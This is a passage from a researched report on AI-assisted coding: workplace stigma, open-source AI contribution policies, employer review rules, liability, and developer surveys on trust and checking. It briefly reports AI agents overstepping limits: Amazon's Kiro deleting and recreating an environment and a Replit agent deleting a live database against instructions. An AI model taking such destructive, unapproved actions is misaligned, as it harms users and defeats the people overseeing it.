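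Other workplaces have changed less. In March and April 2026, the software company Atlassian asked 961 American office workers to judge an email summarising a business proposal. Those who learned that the writer had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for a prominent project. Among people whose own teams celebrated AI, the view that AI users are lazy almost vanished, and AI users were rated as more efficient. These people may already have liked AI, so their team's culture may not explain their views.

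There is little evidence that colleagues now look down on developers who *don't* use AI. Molly Sands, who leads the Atlassian group behind the experiment, said that in technology companies, if you don't use AI, "you're the one who has to explain yourself". That is her impression, and Microsoft's engineers rated people who had worked without AI no lower than those who had used it. The clearest penalties for not using AI come from employers. Coinbase, for example, fired engineers who hadn't tried its AI tools.

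Women may still get less credit for using AI. In a March 2026 poll of 1,000 American adults, Lean In's *The AI gender gap* found that men were nearly 30% more likely than women to be praised for using it at work. Fortune (2026) reported on a test of identical résumés from "Emily" and "James" that reviewers believed were written with AI's help. Emily's was twice as likely to raise doubts about competence. The test included no résumés written without AI, so it can't separate a penalty for women who use AI from ordinary bias against women. Butler and colleagues used gender-neutral names for the authors in their Microsoft study, so it doesn't show whether women who program face such a penalty.

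### Pride, guilt and silence

Developers may also keep quiet because of how they feel about their own work. One engineer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) had gone from writing code to being someone "who prompts an AI and then reads the code". Many people in that study had taken pride in writing code and seen it as part of who they were. Participants in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) finished faster with AI, but many felt guilty about relying on it instead of building their own understanding.

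Guilt doesn't necessarily make people more open about using AI. The 19 computing students in *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) overwhelmingly hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, even though they felt guilty about hiding it. Some dimmed their screens or switched tabs. Students have grades and cheating rules to worry about, so their behaviour is a poor guide to that of professionals, whose employers often pay for the tools.

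Among professionals, the evidence for deliberate hiding is much weaker. In Atlassian's separate survey of 1,006 American office workers, nearly 80% said they were open about AI with their managers and peers. Kashif et al. (2025), in *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, surveyed 111 software practitioners in September and October 2024. Of these, 13.5% always declared AI-written code, 63.1% sometimes did and 23.4% never did. The usual reasons for not declaring it were that they had edited the code heavily or saw no need. One respondent compared using AI to using a spell-checker. Fear of colleagues' opinions wasn't among the categories of answer, though people who are ashamed of something may not volunteer it in a survey. The researchers recruited partly from projects that already declared AI-written code, so the sample probably leans towards openness.

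Public records confirm that developers rarely disclose AI use, but they don't show why. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked at eight scientific Python projects that all ask contributors to disclose AI use. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests from 2026 included a disclosure. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. Functions and pull requests are different units, and contributors to these projects may use AI less than other programmers, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much AI use goes undisclosed.

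Some of that silence comes from the tools' settings. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, collected 14,300 commits, mostly by searching for the names of AI tools. Of the commits that mentioned Claude, 80.5% explicitly credited it with the work, compared with 9.0% for Copilot. Claude Code adds a credit line by default, as Butler and colleagues note, so a developer can disclose AI use without deciding to. Copilot's figure is also lower because some of the commits that mentioned it only added support for Copilot to a program. A developer who accepts Copilot's suggestions and writes an ordinary commit message may not be trying to hide anything.

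### Does silence weaken review?

Suppose a reviewer notices that the invoice page never checks who owns an invoice, and the developer hasn't mentioned that an agent wrote the page. A developer writing it by hand would probably have thought about which customers can see which invoices, so the reviewer might assume that another part of the application enforces the rule. A reviewer who knew that an agent wrote the page would have more reason to ask where the check is, because perhaps nobody thought about the rule.

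Stigma could weaken oversight because developers who expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI don't mention it. Reviewers can rarely tell from the code alone, so they trust an agent's work as they would a colleague's own reasoning. Talking to the developer might reveal that AI was used, but engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported talking to peers less when they programmed with AI.

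The first step holds in some workplaces but apparently not at Microsoft. The second is plausible but poorly supported. Participants in one of Reif and colleagues' experiments said they would be less likely to disclose using AI than using an ordinary software tool, but the situation was hypothetical. The Chinese study linked fear of judgement to avoiding AI, in which case there would be no AI-generated work for a reviewer to miss. Gai did warn in HR Reporter that compulsory disclosure could lead people to lie about how much they use AI.

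Hiding AI use affects code review only if reviewers who know about it would check the code better. Many developers think reviewers would do so. In Kashif et al.'s survey, a quarter of respondents said they declared AI-written code so that people could track it for later review and debugging. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that projects that ask for disclosure give a similar reason.

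It is less clear how reviewers respond. Kraishan found that commits explicitly crediting AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments, with no sign of hostility, but those commits may have differed in other ways, such as being larger or coming from busier projects. In the Microsoft study, where the code was the same, disclosure didn't change the number of comments. Neither study measured whether reviewers found more of the faults when AI use was disclosed, so the claim that stigma leads to missed bugs is still mostly a hypothesis.

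It also gets weaker as AI use spreads. At a company where AI writes three quarters of new code, a reviewer can assume AI was involved and check accordingly, whatever the author says. "AI-assisted" could describe a single completed line or a dozen files that nobody has read. Knowing what the author has checked would help more. When declaring AI-generated code, 18% of Kashif et al.'s respondents included a note on its quality, such as whether a person had changed or tested it. On the invoice page, a reviewer who read "I only tested this with my own account" would know to try a different account next.

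## What human checks do projects and employers require?

Since 2025, more open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, have written down what they expect from contributors who use AI. Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose changes, so a pull request may come from a stranger who never replies. Maintainers have to judge the work mostly from the request itself, while a reviewer at a company can ask a colleague what they tested.

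Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub and found an AI policy in 245 of them, about one in eight. They added 36 more from well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, about 15% forbid AI in code contributions, 76% permit it and 7% encourage it. The researchers traced the history of 92 stand-alone policy files and found that 84 were created in 2026. The search relied on file names and key terms, so it will have missed some rules on projects' own websites, but most popular projects probably still had no written rule in August 2026.

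### Cheap to write, slow to check

Some of the early trouble came from bug reports to curl, a data-transfer program used by billions of devices. Its maintainers paid people who found vulnerabilities, and they began receiving reports, generated by language models, of faults that didn't exist. In July 2025 curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that "AI slop", low-quality AI output that people submit without checking, made up about a fifth of that year's security reports. Only about one report in twenty described a real vulnerability. The project started banning people who sent slop, and at the end of January 2026 it stopped paying for reports.

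*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) explains why a false bug report can be harder to deal with than bad code. A test can catch bad code, but an invented bug looks real until somebody spends time trying to reproduce it. NumPy, SciPy and several other projects therefore accept AI-written code if the contributor discloses it, but forbid AI-written bug descriptions.

Better models have solved only part of this problem. In spring 2026, Stenberg wrote that a large number of reports, many of them good, had mostly replaced the slop, but handling them still took hours a day.

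Pull requests raise a similar problem. Before AI, writing even a mediocre change to an unfamiliar program took some work, and many people gave up before submitting anything. Robles and German argue that maintainers could treat this effort as evidence that the change might be worth reading and the contributor worth teaching. An agent can now produce the change, its tests, the description and the replies to the reviewer's comments, so a polished request is no longer much evidence of either.

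*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies that give some idea of how maintainers and contributors experience this. Baltes and colleagues analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about AI slop and found that the burden on reviewers was one of three main themes. People who post about slop are likely to be annoyed by it, so this doesn't measure how common it is. Afroz and colleagues followed 294 projects and estimated that they merged pull requests from one-time contributors at a rate 18% lower than they otherwise would have. Some of the rejected changes may have been poor, but newcomers who wrote careful ones may also be finding it harder to get them considered.

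### Projects that ban AI-written code

Gentoo, a version of Linux, was among the first projects to ban AI-assisted contributions. Its council approved the rule on 14 April 2024, unanimously according to Górny (2024), the developer who had proposed it. Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) forbids any contribution created with the help of language-processing AI tools. It allows Gentoo to distribute AI software, and other people's programs that AI helped to write, so AI-written code can still reach users' computers.

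heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* reports that Górny gave three reasons: copyright, quality and ethics. He accepted that a model could help someone who knew what they were doing, but didn't trust every contributor to use one that way. The ethical objections included energy use and the treatment of workers. The analyst firm RedMonk's *generative ai policy landscape in open source* (2026), which maps 70 organisations' policies, groups the concerns behind them under the same three headings.

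QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, banned AI-generated contributions in June 2025, mainly on legal grounds. Like many projects, it requires contributors to sign off each change under the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it. QEMU's *Code provenance* said that contributors couldn't honestly sign off a model's output because its copyright status was unsettled. A model may also reproduce code from its training data whose licence conflicts with QEMU's. Maintainers were to decline any contribution they knew or suspected contained AI output. Contributors could still use AI for research or debugging if they kept its output out of their contributions.

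The Zig programming language project forbids AI-written text as well as code. Its developers' main argument is that they review newcomers' first changes, which are often weak, partly because those newcomers may become trusted contributors. If a model wrote the change, the reviewers' explanations teach nobody. This argument would hold however good the model's code became.

Robles and German compared the reasons given by 42 projects that prohibit AI contributions with those given by 34 that accept them under conditions. Most of the other projects in their sample of 209 permitted AI, and none of those gave a reason.

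| Reason | Projects with bans (of 42) | Projects with conditions (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 34 | 30 |
| Code quality and correctness | 33 | 34 |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 | 9 |
| Contributors' learning | 14 | 12 |

Projects with and without bans both worry about reviewers' time and bad code, so these worries can't explain why some chose a ban. Copyright concerns differ much more clearly between the two groups. Fifteen of the projects with bans also mentioned the DCO or a similar certificate, and eight objected to AI companies' treatment of workers, use of other people's work or effects on the environment. Only three specifically mentioned security.

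The sample can't show how common bans are because half of it came from a list that volunteers compiled around this debate. On that list, 36% of projects prohibited AI. The categories are also a little loose. Robles and German quote Ghostty, a terminal program, when discussing the reasons for bans, but its policy allows AI if contributors disclose it and understand the code.

### Permission with disclosure

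The Linux kernel project accepts AI-assisted code. Contributors mark it with an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message, and only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies the change under the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The person who signs must review the code, check that its licence is compatible and take responsibility for it. In May 2026, Tsirkin (2026), in *[PATCH] code-provenance*, proposed an exception to QEMU's ban on AI-generated code, modelled on the kernel's labels.

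At first the kernel's developers also required the name of the model. Hora and colleagues report that the developers have since dropped this requirement to avoid giving companies free advertising. A reviewer who sees "Assisted-by" therefore learns that AI was involved, but may not learn which tool the contributor used or how much of the change it wrote.

Of the 281 policies, 49% require disclosure of AI use, 5% explicitly do not require it, and the rest give no instruction. ClickHouse, a database project, tells contributors that AI is a normal tool, like a keyboard, and that they needn't mention it. The project behind Goose, an AI agent, considers it odd for contributors not to use AI.

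Projects that want disclosure differ on its form, so even a careful contributor can break a project's rules by leaving Claude Code's default setting unchanged. The data-processing project Kafka accepts the co-author line that Claude Code adds by default as disclosure. RustPython, a version of the Python language, forbids that line and requires "Assisted-by" with the agent and model. Requests, a popular Python library, tells contributors to remove any AI co-author line and take ownership of everything they submit.

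Thresholds vary as well. Some projects ask about only "significant" or "substantial" AI use. Godot, a tool for making video games, defines the term, and presumes that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial unless someone shows otherwise. That may be sensible for copyright, since nobody can easily claim ownership of a few ordinary lines. But it is a poor guide to risk, since the faulty invoice page had only four lines.

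A few projects ask contributors how much of the work AI did. PicoClaw, an AI assistant whose own code is largely AI-written, has them choose one of three levels: fully AI-generated and then checked by the contributor, mostly AI-generated with significant changes, or mostly human-written. Reviewers learn more from this than from a yes or no, but a contributor could choose the first level after checking almost nothing. Some maintainers have begun asking for evidence instead. Hora and colleagues found changes to policy files with descriptions such as "require proof that AI-assisted PRs actually work" (PRs are pull requests).

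### Someone who can explain the change

LLVM, a collection of tools that turn source code into programs a computer can run, adopted a policy in early 2026 that lets contributors use any tool but requires them to read and review its output before asking anyone else to look at it. The contributor counts as the author, is responsible for the change, and should be able to discuss it during review. LLVM also bars AI agents from acting in the project's spaces without a person's approval.

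Policies require human involvement much more often than they ban AI. Hora and colleagues found that 67% of policies require a high level of involvement, such as reviewing, testing or being able to explain the change. Three policies explicitly accept low involvement. In 43%, contributors are responsible for what they submit, and no policy releases them from that responsibility.

A requirement that contributors understand their code is closer to what a reviewer needs than a disclosure label is. Someone who understood the invoice page could have said what happens when a customer types another invoice number. But a maintainer can't tell from a diff whether the contributor understands the code. They have to ask questions, and the contributor can paste those into a chatbot and post its answers.

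This helps explain why projects are stricter about conversation than about code. Among the 281 policies, 28% forbid AI-written comments and other communication, twice as many as permit them. DuckDB, a database project, may hide or close comments that its maintainers believe AI wrote. Such a rule disadvantages people who write English with difficulty, and some projects accommodate them. Directus, another database tool, allows contributors to use AI to draft, refine or translate their messages.

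LLVM also forbids using AI on tasks labelled "good first issue". These tasks are rarely urgent, and maintainers leave them open so that newcomers can learn how the project works. If an agent fixes one, a newcomer loses that chance to learn. Robles and German found six projects with this kind of protection. Five others, including Ghostty, exempt their own maintainers from the restrictions on AI, on the grounds that these people, who are already trusted with access to the code, have shown good judgement.

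Reviewers also seem to want someone to be clearly responsible for AI-authored code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored pull request, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one. Respondents also wanted to know who would maintain the code after it was merged. Few policies address the possibility that a contributor who can explain a change today may have left by the time it breaks.

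When contributors ignore the rules, maintainers mostly respond by closing the pull request. Hora and colleagues counted 91 policies that list this as a consequence and 39 that list banning or blocking the person. They conclude that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden" despite the general tolerance of AI, but they found only 26 policies, about 9%, that explicitly exclude such agents. Rules that require a person to understand each change would exclude many more agents in practice.

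Some projects address AI agents directly. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, instructs any agent working without human oversight to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. This works only if the agent reads and follows the policy, and the people who send out such agents may have no reason to ensure that it does.

### Do the rules work?

Bans on AI-written code are hard to enforce because reviewers can't reliably recognise it. A contributor can turn off the agent's signature, tidy up the comments and submit the code under their own name. Disclosure rules are hard to enforce for the same reason, and few pull requests in the scientific Python projects described earlier included the disclosure those projects ask for.

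Maintainers who rely on suspicion will also wrongly suspect some contributors of hiding AI use. Deno, which runs programs written in JavaScript, promises no penalty for using AI but rejects pull requests that its maintainers suspect of hiding it. A contributor who wrote every line alone has no good way to prove it. Much of the burden of a strict rule therefore falls on honest contributors, who have to either give up a useful tool or defend their own work, while dishonest ones may go unnoticed.

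Supporters of bans can reply that a rule needn't catch everyone to be useful. It discourages honest people from submitting AI-written code, and it lets a maintainer close an obvious piece of slop in seconds without arguing about its merits. Enforcing a condition such as "you must understand your code" requires a conversation first, which uses up the time the rule was supposed to save. This is a strong practical argument for a few volunteers facing a queue of requests from strangers, but a weaker one for a project that receives good AI-assisted changes and needs them.

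The legal argument for bans has been losing force, at least for some of the people who accepted it. In May 2026 Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, proposed replacing QEMU's ban with limited permission. He noted that projects accepting AI-assisted code hadn't run into serious legal trouble so far, and that companies such as Red Hat, which sells open-source software, had judged the risk acceptable. He still took the possibility of copied code seriously. His plan was to allow AI where QEMU could easily remove the result if a problem emerged later:

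- mechanical changes, such as renaming something throughout the program
- bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting tests
- documentation and comments
- tests, provided that the contributor confirms each one fails without the code it is meant to check

A maintainer would have to agree in advance to anything larger. Contributors would add a line stating what they had used AI for, such as "tests" or "code (refactoring)", because a reviewer learns more from that than from the name of a model.

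Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected that whether maintainers should be able to grant exceptions depends on why the limits exist. If the limits are meant to save maintainers' time, a maintainer can reasonably choose to spend that time on a particular change. But if they exist because QEMU might one day have to remove copied code, the whole project bears the risk, and a single maintainer shouldn't be able to waive the rule. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might be able to tell when code is so specific to QEMU that accidental copying is very unlikely. An earlier proposal, *[RFC PATCH 3/4] docs/code-provenance*, addressed part of the problem by barring maintainers from granting exceptions for their own patches.

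Maydell was least enthusiastic about AI-written documentation, which most people would consider the safest item on the list. He argued that code has to compile and pass tests, while only human readers can catch errors in documentation. Documentation also records what the developers intended. If a model writes it by describing the code, it will describe the bugs as well, and a later reviewer can no longer use it to find out what the code was supposed to do. For example, a model could accurately document that the invoice page returns whichever invoice a logged-in customer requests, and a reviewer would then mistake the fault for intended behavior.

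It is less clear whether policies change what contributors do. Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich studied 385 policies and, according to Hora and colleagues, found more disclosure of AI use, more engaged maintainers and fuller review discussions after projects adopted one. But projects may adopt a policy just as their maintainers start paying closer attention to AI, and that attention would produce some of the same changes by itself. More disclosure is the most plausible direct effect, since contributors are more likely to disclose AI use when asked.

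Projects are still adjusting their rules. Half of the 92 policy files have changed since their creation, mostly to make conditions clearer. At least one project, NetBox, replaced a ban on AI-generated pull requests with instructions for agents. Hora and colleagues suggest that open source isn't becoming more restrictive, because 83% of their policies permit or encourage AI, compared with 78% in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, which two of them published a few months earlier. That comparison is weak evidence because the earlier study counted every project that discouraged AI as restrictive, while the later one counted only those that forbade it and used a larger and differently chosen sample.

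### What employers require

Employers have less reason to ban AI-written code. They know who their developers are and can train, question or fire them. They can also buy some protection against the copyright risk. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims over what the tools produced, if the customers kept its safeguards on. Bonzini pointed out that QEMU's volunteers don't have a company's lawyers to defend them.

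Most employers' approval rules are private, but many companies required a second person's approval long before AI wrote any code. Sometimes customers or auditors insist on it. When a company that handles payment cards relies on manual code reviews, the PCI DSS security standard requires the reviewer to be someone other than the original author and to know how to write secure code. Management must also approve the result before release.

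Agents complicate rules of this kind because the developer who requested the code can claim to be its reviewer. If an agent counts as the author of the invoice page, the developer who asked for it could read, approve and release it, and the record would show two parties. GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval for code written by its own agent, but companies that use other agents have to write such a rule themselves. A sensible rule requires a second person, because any misunderstanding in the request is likely to carry over into the requester's review.

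Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems, after an outage involving its AI coding agent, Kiro, though it denied that the AI was at fault. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an Amazon Web Services tool for tracking costs had been down for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let Kiro make changes and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error, saying that Kiro requests permission by default but the engineer had broader access than expected.

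Both accounts can be true. An engineer with too much access could have deleted the environment by hand, but an agent with the same access could do it faster and for reasons nobody had anticipated. Peer review of access is reasonable either way.

In March, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that an internal note listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal page.

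If Amazon is right, a rule about AI-written code would have prevented none of these outages. An engineer who reads a chatbot's advice and then types the change may not think of it as AI-assisted. Business Insider reported a broader measure, under which engineers working on several hundred of the most important retail systems would need two people to review their changes for 90 days. That rule depends on what a change could break, which a company usually knows, while a rule for AI-assisted changes depends on engineers reporting how they worked, and disclosure rates in open source give little reason to rely on that. Requiring senior engineers to approve every AI-assisted change could also become a formality at a company where most changes are AI-assisted, because their time is limited.

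Other limits keep agents away from live systems. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells online programming tools. The agent deleted the application's live database, although Lemkin had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent without the password for a live database can't delete it, even if it fails to follow an instruction like Lemkin's.

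None of these limits would have stopped the invoice page, because it deletes nothing and the agent can write it without access to a live system. Of the employers' rules discussed here, only a second approval could have caught it, and only if the second person asked who else could open the invoice.

### Who answers for a fault?

Almost every policy that addresses the question makes the person who submits the code responsible for it. In open source, this responsibility is mainly social. Contributors have to answer questions and fix what they broke, and they may lose the right to contribute. They rarely owe anyone money, because open-source licences usually disclaim liability for faults. The "Signed-off-by" line originally certified only that the contributor had the right to submit the code. QEMU's rules also treat it as a statement that the author takes responsibility for the entire patch,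 including any AI-generated parts.

A developer may have to explain a fault to a manager, but customers and regulators will usually hold the company responsible. If an employer sets targets for AI-written code and also makes developers personally answerable for every line, they may have to produce more code than they have time to understand.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act places the legal duty on the manufacturer, meaning whoever sells a product with digital elements under their own name. It makes no exception for code that a model wrote. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72. Most of the Act's other requirements, including designing products securely and handling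 vulnerabilities throughout a product's supported life, apply from 11 December 2027.

Manufacturers will also have to take care when they include other people's components, including open-source ones. Volunteers who contribute to a project they don't sell have no such duties. Organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines under the Act. A company that builds an AI-written open-source library into its product therefore can't pass the responsibility to the library's volunteers, and may want to know how they reviewed the code.

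The Act requires regular and effective security tests and reviews, but lets the manufacturer decide how to do them. It does not require a person to read each change. A company could use one AI model to write the code and another to review it, but would remain responsible for the result.

A subscription company that sells only an online service might fall outside the Act, which mainly covers products such as devices and installed software. Its faulty invoice page would still expose customers' personal data. Under the EU's data protection law, the company would normally have 72 hours after discovering the leak to notify the regulator, and would have to describe what happened and its response. The deadline would be the same whether a developer or an agent left out the ownership check.

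## How much do developers say they trust and check AI-written code?

Rules can require a person to check AI-written code, but much of the checking happens unrecorded on a developer's own screen. Surveys of developers cover both trust and checking, but their headline results seem to contradict each other. According to Stack Overflow, a third of developers trusted the output of AI tools in 2025, and 87% did in 2026. Sonar reports that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always check it. Differences in the exact questions explain much of the apparent contradiction.

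### Did developers lose trust in 2025?

In 2024 and 2025, Stack Overflow asked how much people trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their development work. The answers in Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and those that Stack Overflow (2025) published a year later look like a clear loss of trust:

| Answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly trust | 2.7% | 3.1% |
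| Somewhat trust | 40.3% | 29.6% |
| Neither (for 2025, the remainder) | 26.6% | about 22% |
| Somewhat distrust | 22.5% | 26.1% |
| Highly distrust | 7.9% | 19.6% |

Overall, trust fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and distrust rose from 30% to 46%, but the two years' percentages cover different groups of people. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the trust question, roughly the number who said they used AI tools, so Stack Overflow seems to have asked only users. In 2025, nearly everyone who answered the question about AI use also answered the one about trust, including the 21.5% who didn't use AI tools.

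People who avoid AI tools probably trust them less, and there were enough of them to affect the 2025 results. If every non-user that year had chosen one of the two distrust answers, about 42% of users would have trusted the tools and 31% would have distrusted them, almost exactly as in 2024. Some non-users were surely neutral or trusting, so trust among users probably fell, but by less than the ten points in the headline. The fall in favourable views of AI tools, from 72% to 60%, has a similar problem, because the 2024 figure left out people who had no plans to use them.

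The mix of countries in a survey can also change the overall trust figure. In a press release about the 2025 survey, Stack Overflow (2025) reported that 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. If Indian developers replaced German developers in a tenth of the sample, overall trust would rise by more than three points with no change in anyone's opinion.

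### 29%, 31% or 33%?

Stack Overflow has published at least three different figures for trust in 2025. The 33% figure combines people who highly or somewhat trusted the tools. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 29%, down from 40%. Both numbers match the "somewhat trust" answers alone, 29.6% and 40.3%, with the decimals cut off, so the 29% probably leaves out the few people who highly trusted the tools. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said trust fell from "about 40 percent" to "about 30 percent".

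The 2026 results list the 31% as the previous year's figure, but its origin is less clear. It may come from the wrong group, since 31% of developers with more than ten years' experience trusted the tools in 2025. But Stack Overflow also reported that 31% *distrusted* AI tools in 2024, and it doesn't explain which figure it used.

Some of the company's other summaries matter more than a difference of a few points, because they change what people said. The post with the 29% figure also says that 66% of developers spend more time fixing AI-generated code that is almost right. In the survey, 66% had been frustrated by answers that were almost right, and 45% by debugging that took longer. The press release says three quarters of users "don't trust AI answers". Those respondents had imagined a future in which AI could do most coding. They said they would still ask another person when they didn't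 trust its answer, which even a developer who trusts AI nearly all the time could say.

### Why 87% isn't a rise from 31%

When Stack Overflow (2026) published its 2026 results, it called the 87% "a huge increase from 31% last year". The question had changed. It no longer mentioned accuracy, it now covered agents as well as other tools, and the scale from trust to distrust had gone. Respondents could instead say that they trusted AI output:

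- when they could easily verify it (48.0%)
- for many tasks, but not for important work decisions (16.3%)
- for low-risk work tasks only (16.3%)
- for many tasks, including important work decisions (6.6%)

Another 12.3% didn't trust it for most work tasks, and 0.5% were unsure or didn't use AI.

The 87% is the total of the four answers in the list, three of which set a condition. A developer who thinks AI tools often make mistakes, and therefore tests everything they produce, might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026, the natural choice for a developer with the same opinion and habits was to trust AI output when it is easy to verify, which Stack Overflow counts as trust.

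It would be just as misleading to count only the people who trust AI for many tasks and say that trust fell from 33% to 23%. The group answering the question had also changed again. Almost nobody chose the answer for people who don't use AI, although about 17% of the survey's respondents used no AI tools at work, so the question seems to have gone mainly to users.

The question about favourable views of AI tools changed less, and favourable answers rose only from 60% to 62%. If trust had almost tripled, favourable views would probably have risen more. Trust among users may have grown in 2026 as the tools improved, but we can't tell from these answers by how much.

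DORA, Google's research programme on how software teams work, words its question differently again. It asks how much people trusted the quality of AI-generated code, and DORA's *Survey Questions* lists the possible answers as "not at all", "a little", "somewhat", "a lot" and "a great deal". In DORA's 2025 survey, 7% chose "not at all". By the method Stack Overflow used in 2026, around 93% of DORA's respondents had some trust in AI-written code, while Stack Overflow's own figure for 2025 was 33%.

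For human oversight, the most informative result from 2026 may be that 48% trust what they can easily verify. But they may not actually verify it, and they can misjudge what is easy to verify. For example, a developer who tried the invoice page with only their own account would think it was easy to verify.

Stack Overflow presents another 2026 result as showing how people verify AI's answers, reporting that 93% "think that it all comes down to citing your sources". The 93% are people who rated sources as at least somewhat important, so the result describes what people want from an AI tool rather than what they do with its output. A source might help someone check a factual answer, but a reviewer couldn't use one to find out whether customers are supposed to see each other's invoices.

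Distrust doesn't prove that developers check AI-written code, either, since they can distrust it and use it anyway. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, nonetheless took the 2025 results to mean that "trust but verify" had become developers' default way of working. In a 2025 survey by the Solidity project, 88% of developers used AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output. Solidity is a programming language for blockchain programs, which often handle money, so these developers may check carefully given what a mistake could cost, but the two figures don't measure checking.

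### How many always check?

In October 2025, Sonar asked more directly about checking in a survey of 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers and had used AI at work in the past year. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) prints the statements that respondents rated on a five-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree".

Only 4% of respondents completely agreed with the statement "I trust that AI code is functionally correct". Sonar describes the other 96% as not fully trusting AI-written code, a group that includes the 25% who somewhat agreed and the 23% who neither agreed nor disagreed. When given the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", 48% completely agreed, 27% somewhat agreed, 11% were neutral and 14% disagreed.

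For both headlines, Sonar counted only developers who completely agreed. The 61% who agreed that AI "often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable" include those who only somewhat agreed. If Sonar had included them in the headlines too, it would have reported that 29% of developers trust AI-written code and 75% always check it.

Sonar sells tools that check code, and this way of counting makes them look more necessary. In its summary of the survey, Sonar also advertises that users of its product are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code. Companies that pay for such a tool may be more careful in other ways, so the survey can't show that the tool caused the difference.

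Still, 48% is the better estimate of how many developers say they *always* check, because someone who only somewhat agrees that they always check presumably skips it now and then. This doesn't mean the other 52% never check. Some may read everything except one-line completions, and even the 3% who completely disagreed could include someone who checks most of the time and objects to "always".

Answers also depend on when developers commit, because Sonar's statement ends with "before committing it". Some developers commit every few minutes as a backup, then read the whole change before they open a pull request. They could honestly disagree with the statement and still be careful. A developer who completely agrees may check the code only by running the program once.

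Answers to another Sonar question suggest that few developers skip checking entirely. About 95% said they spend at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 59% called that effort moderate or substantial. But because the question includes correcting, a developer who only fixes obvious failures could also have given one of these answers.

Developers disagree about whether AI-written code takes more effort to review than their colleagues' code. While 38% said it takes more, 27% said it takes less, and about a third saw no difference or weren't sure. Effort doesn't measure how many mistakes reviewers find, because tidy generated code can be easy to review when its faults are hard to see.

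Sonar also asked whether teams had changed how they approach code quality because of AI. Of the respondents, 36% said their teams had become more rigorous in their reviews, 12% said less rigorous, and 29% said they were still working out what to change. For security, 37% said their teams had become more rigorous and 7% said less.

These answers mostly describe an earlier way of using AI. In October 2025, only a quarter of Sonar's respondents used agents regularly, while about three quarters had used Copilot and nearly as many had used ChatGPT. Checking a function pasted from a chat window takes much less time than checking an agent's changes to a dozen files, so developers who truthfully said in 2025 that they always checked AI-written code may have found that harder to do in 2026.

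### What reviewers say they demand

Sonar's statement was about developers' own code, while Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners how they judge other people's pull requests. They asked matching questions about pull requests written mainly by a person and those written mainly by an AI. The same people answered both sets, so a difference between the answers can't come from one group of reviewers being stricter than another.

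| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are usually what settles approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| If in doubt, approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If in doubt, ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| If in doubt, ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
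| If in doubt, refuse approval until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

About 65% trusted the AI-authored request less, 24% trusted both equally and 11% trusted the AI-authored one more. Experienced developers were about as wary as beginners. For human-authored requests, 78% of reviewers considered the author's track record. For AI-authored ones, 58% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI tool, and only 32% considered the tool's reputation.

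When the researchers asked directly, 61% said they needed more evidence before approving AI-authored changes, 28% needed about the same and 11% needed less. Reviewers were more likely to run or inspect tests for tricky logic in AI-authored code (65%, against 52%), but less likely to treat tests as decisive for approval. Some complained that AI-written tests were superficial. Such tests are still worth running, because a failure reveals a problem even if a pass doesn't prove much.

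One in five reviewers said they would rewrite part of the tricky logic themselves to verify AI-authored code, about twice as many as for human-authored code. But the average number of checking methods was about the same: 2.9 for AI-authored code and 3.0 for human-authored code. The survey didn't measure how long reviewers spend checking.

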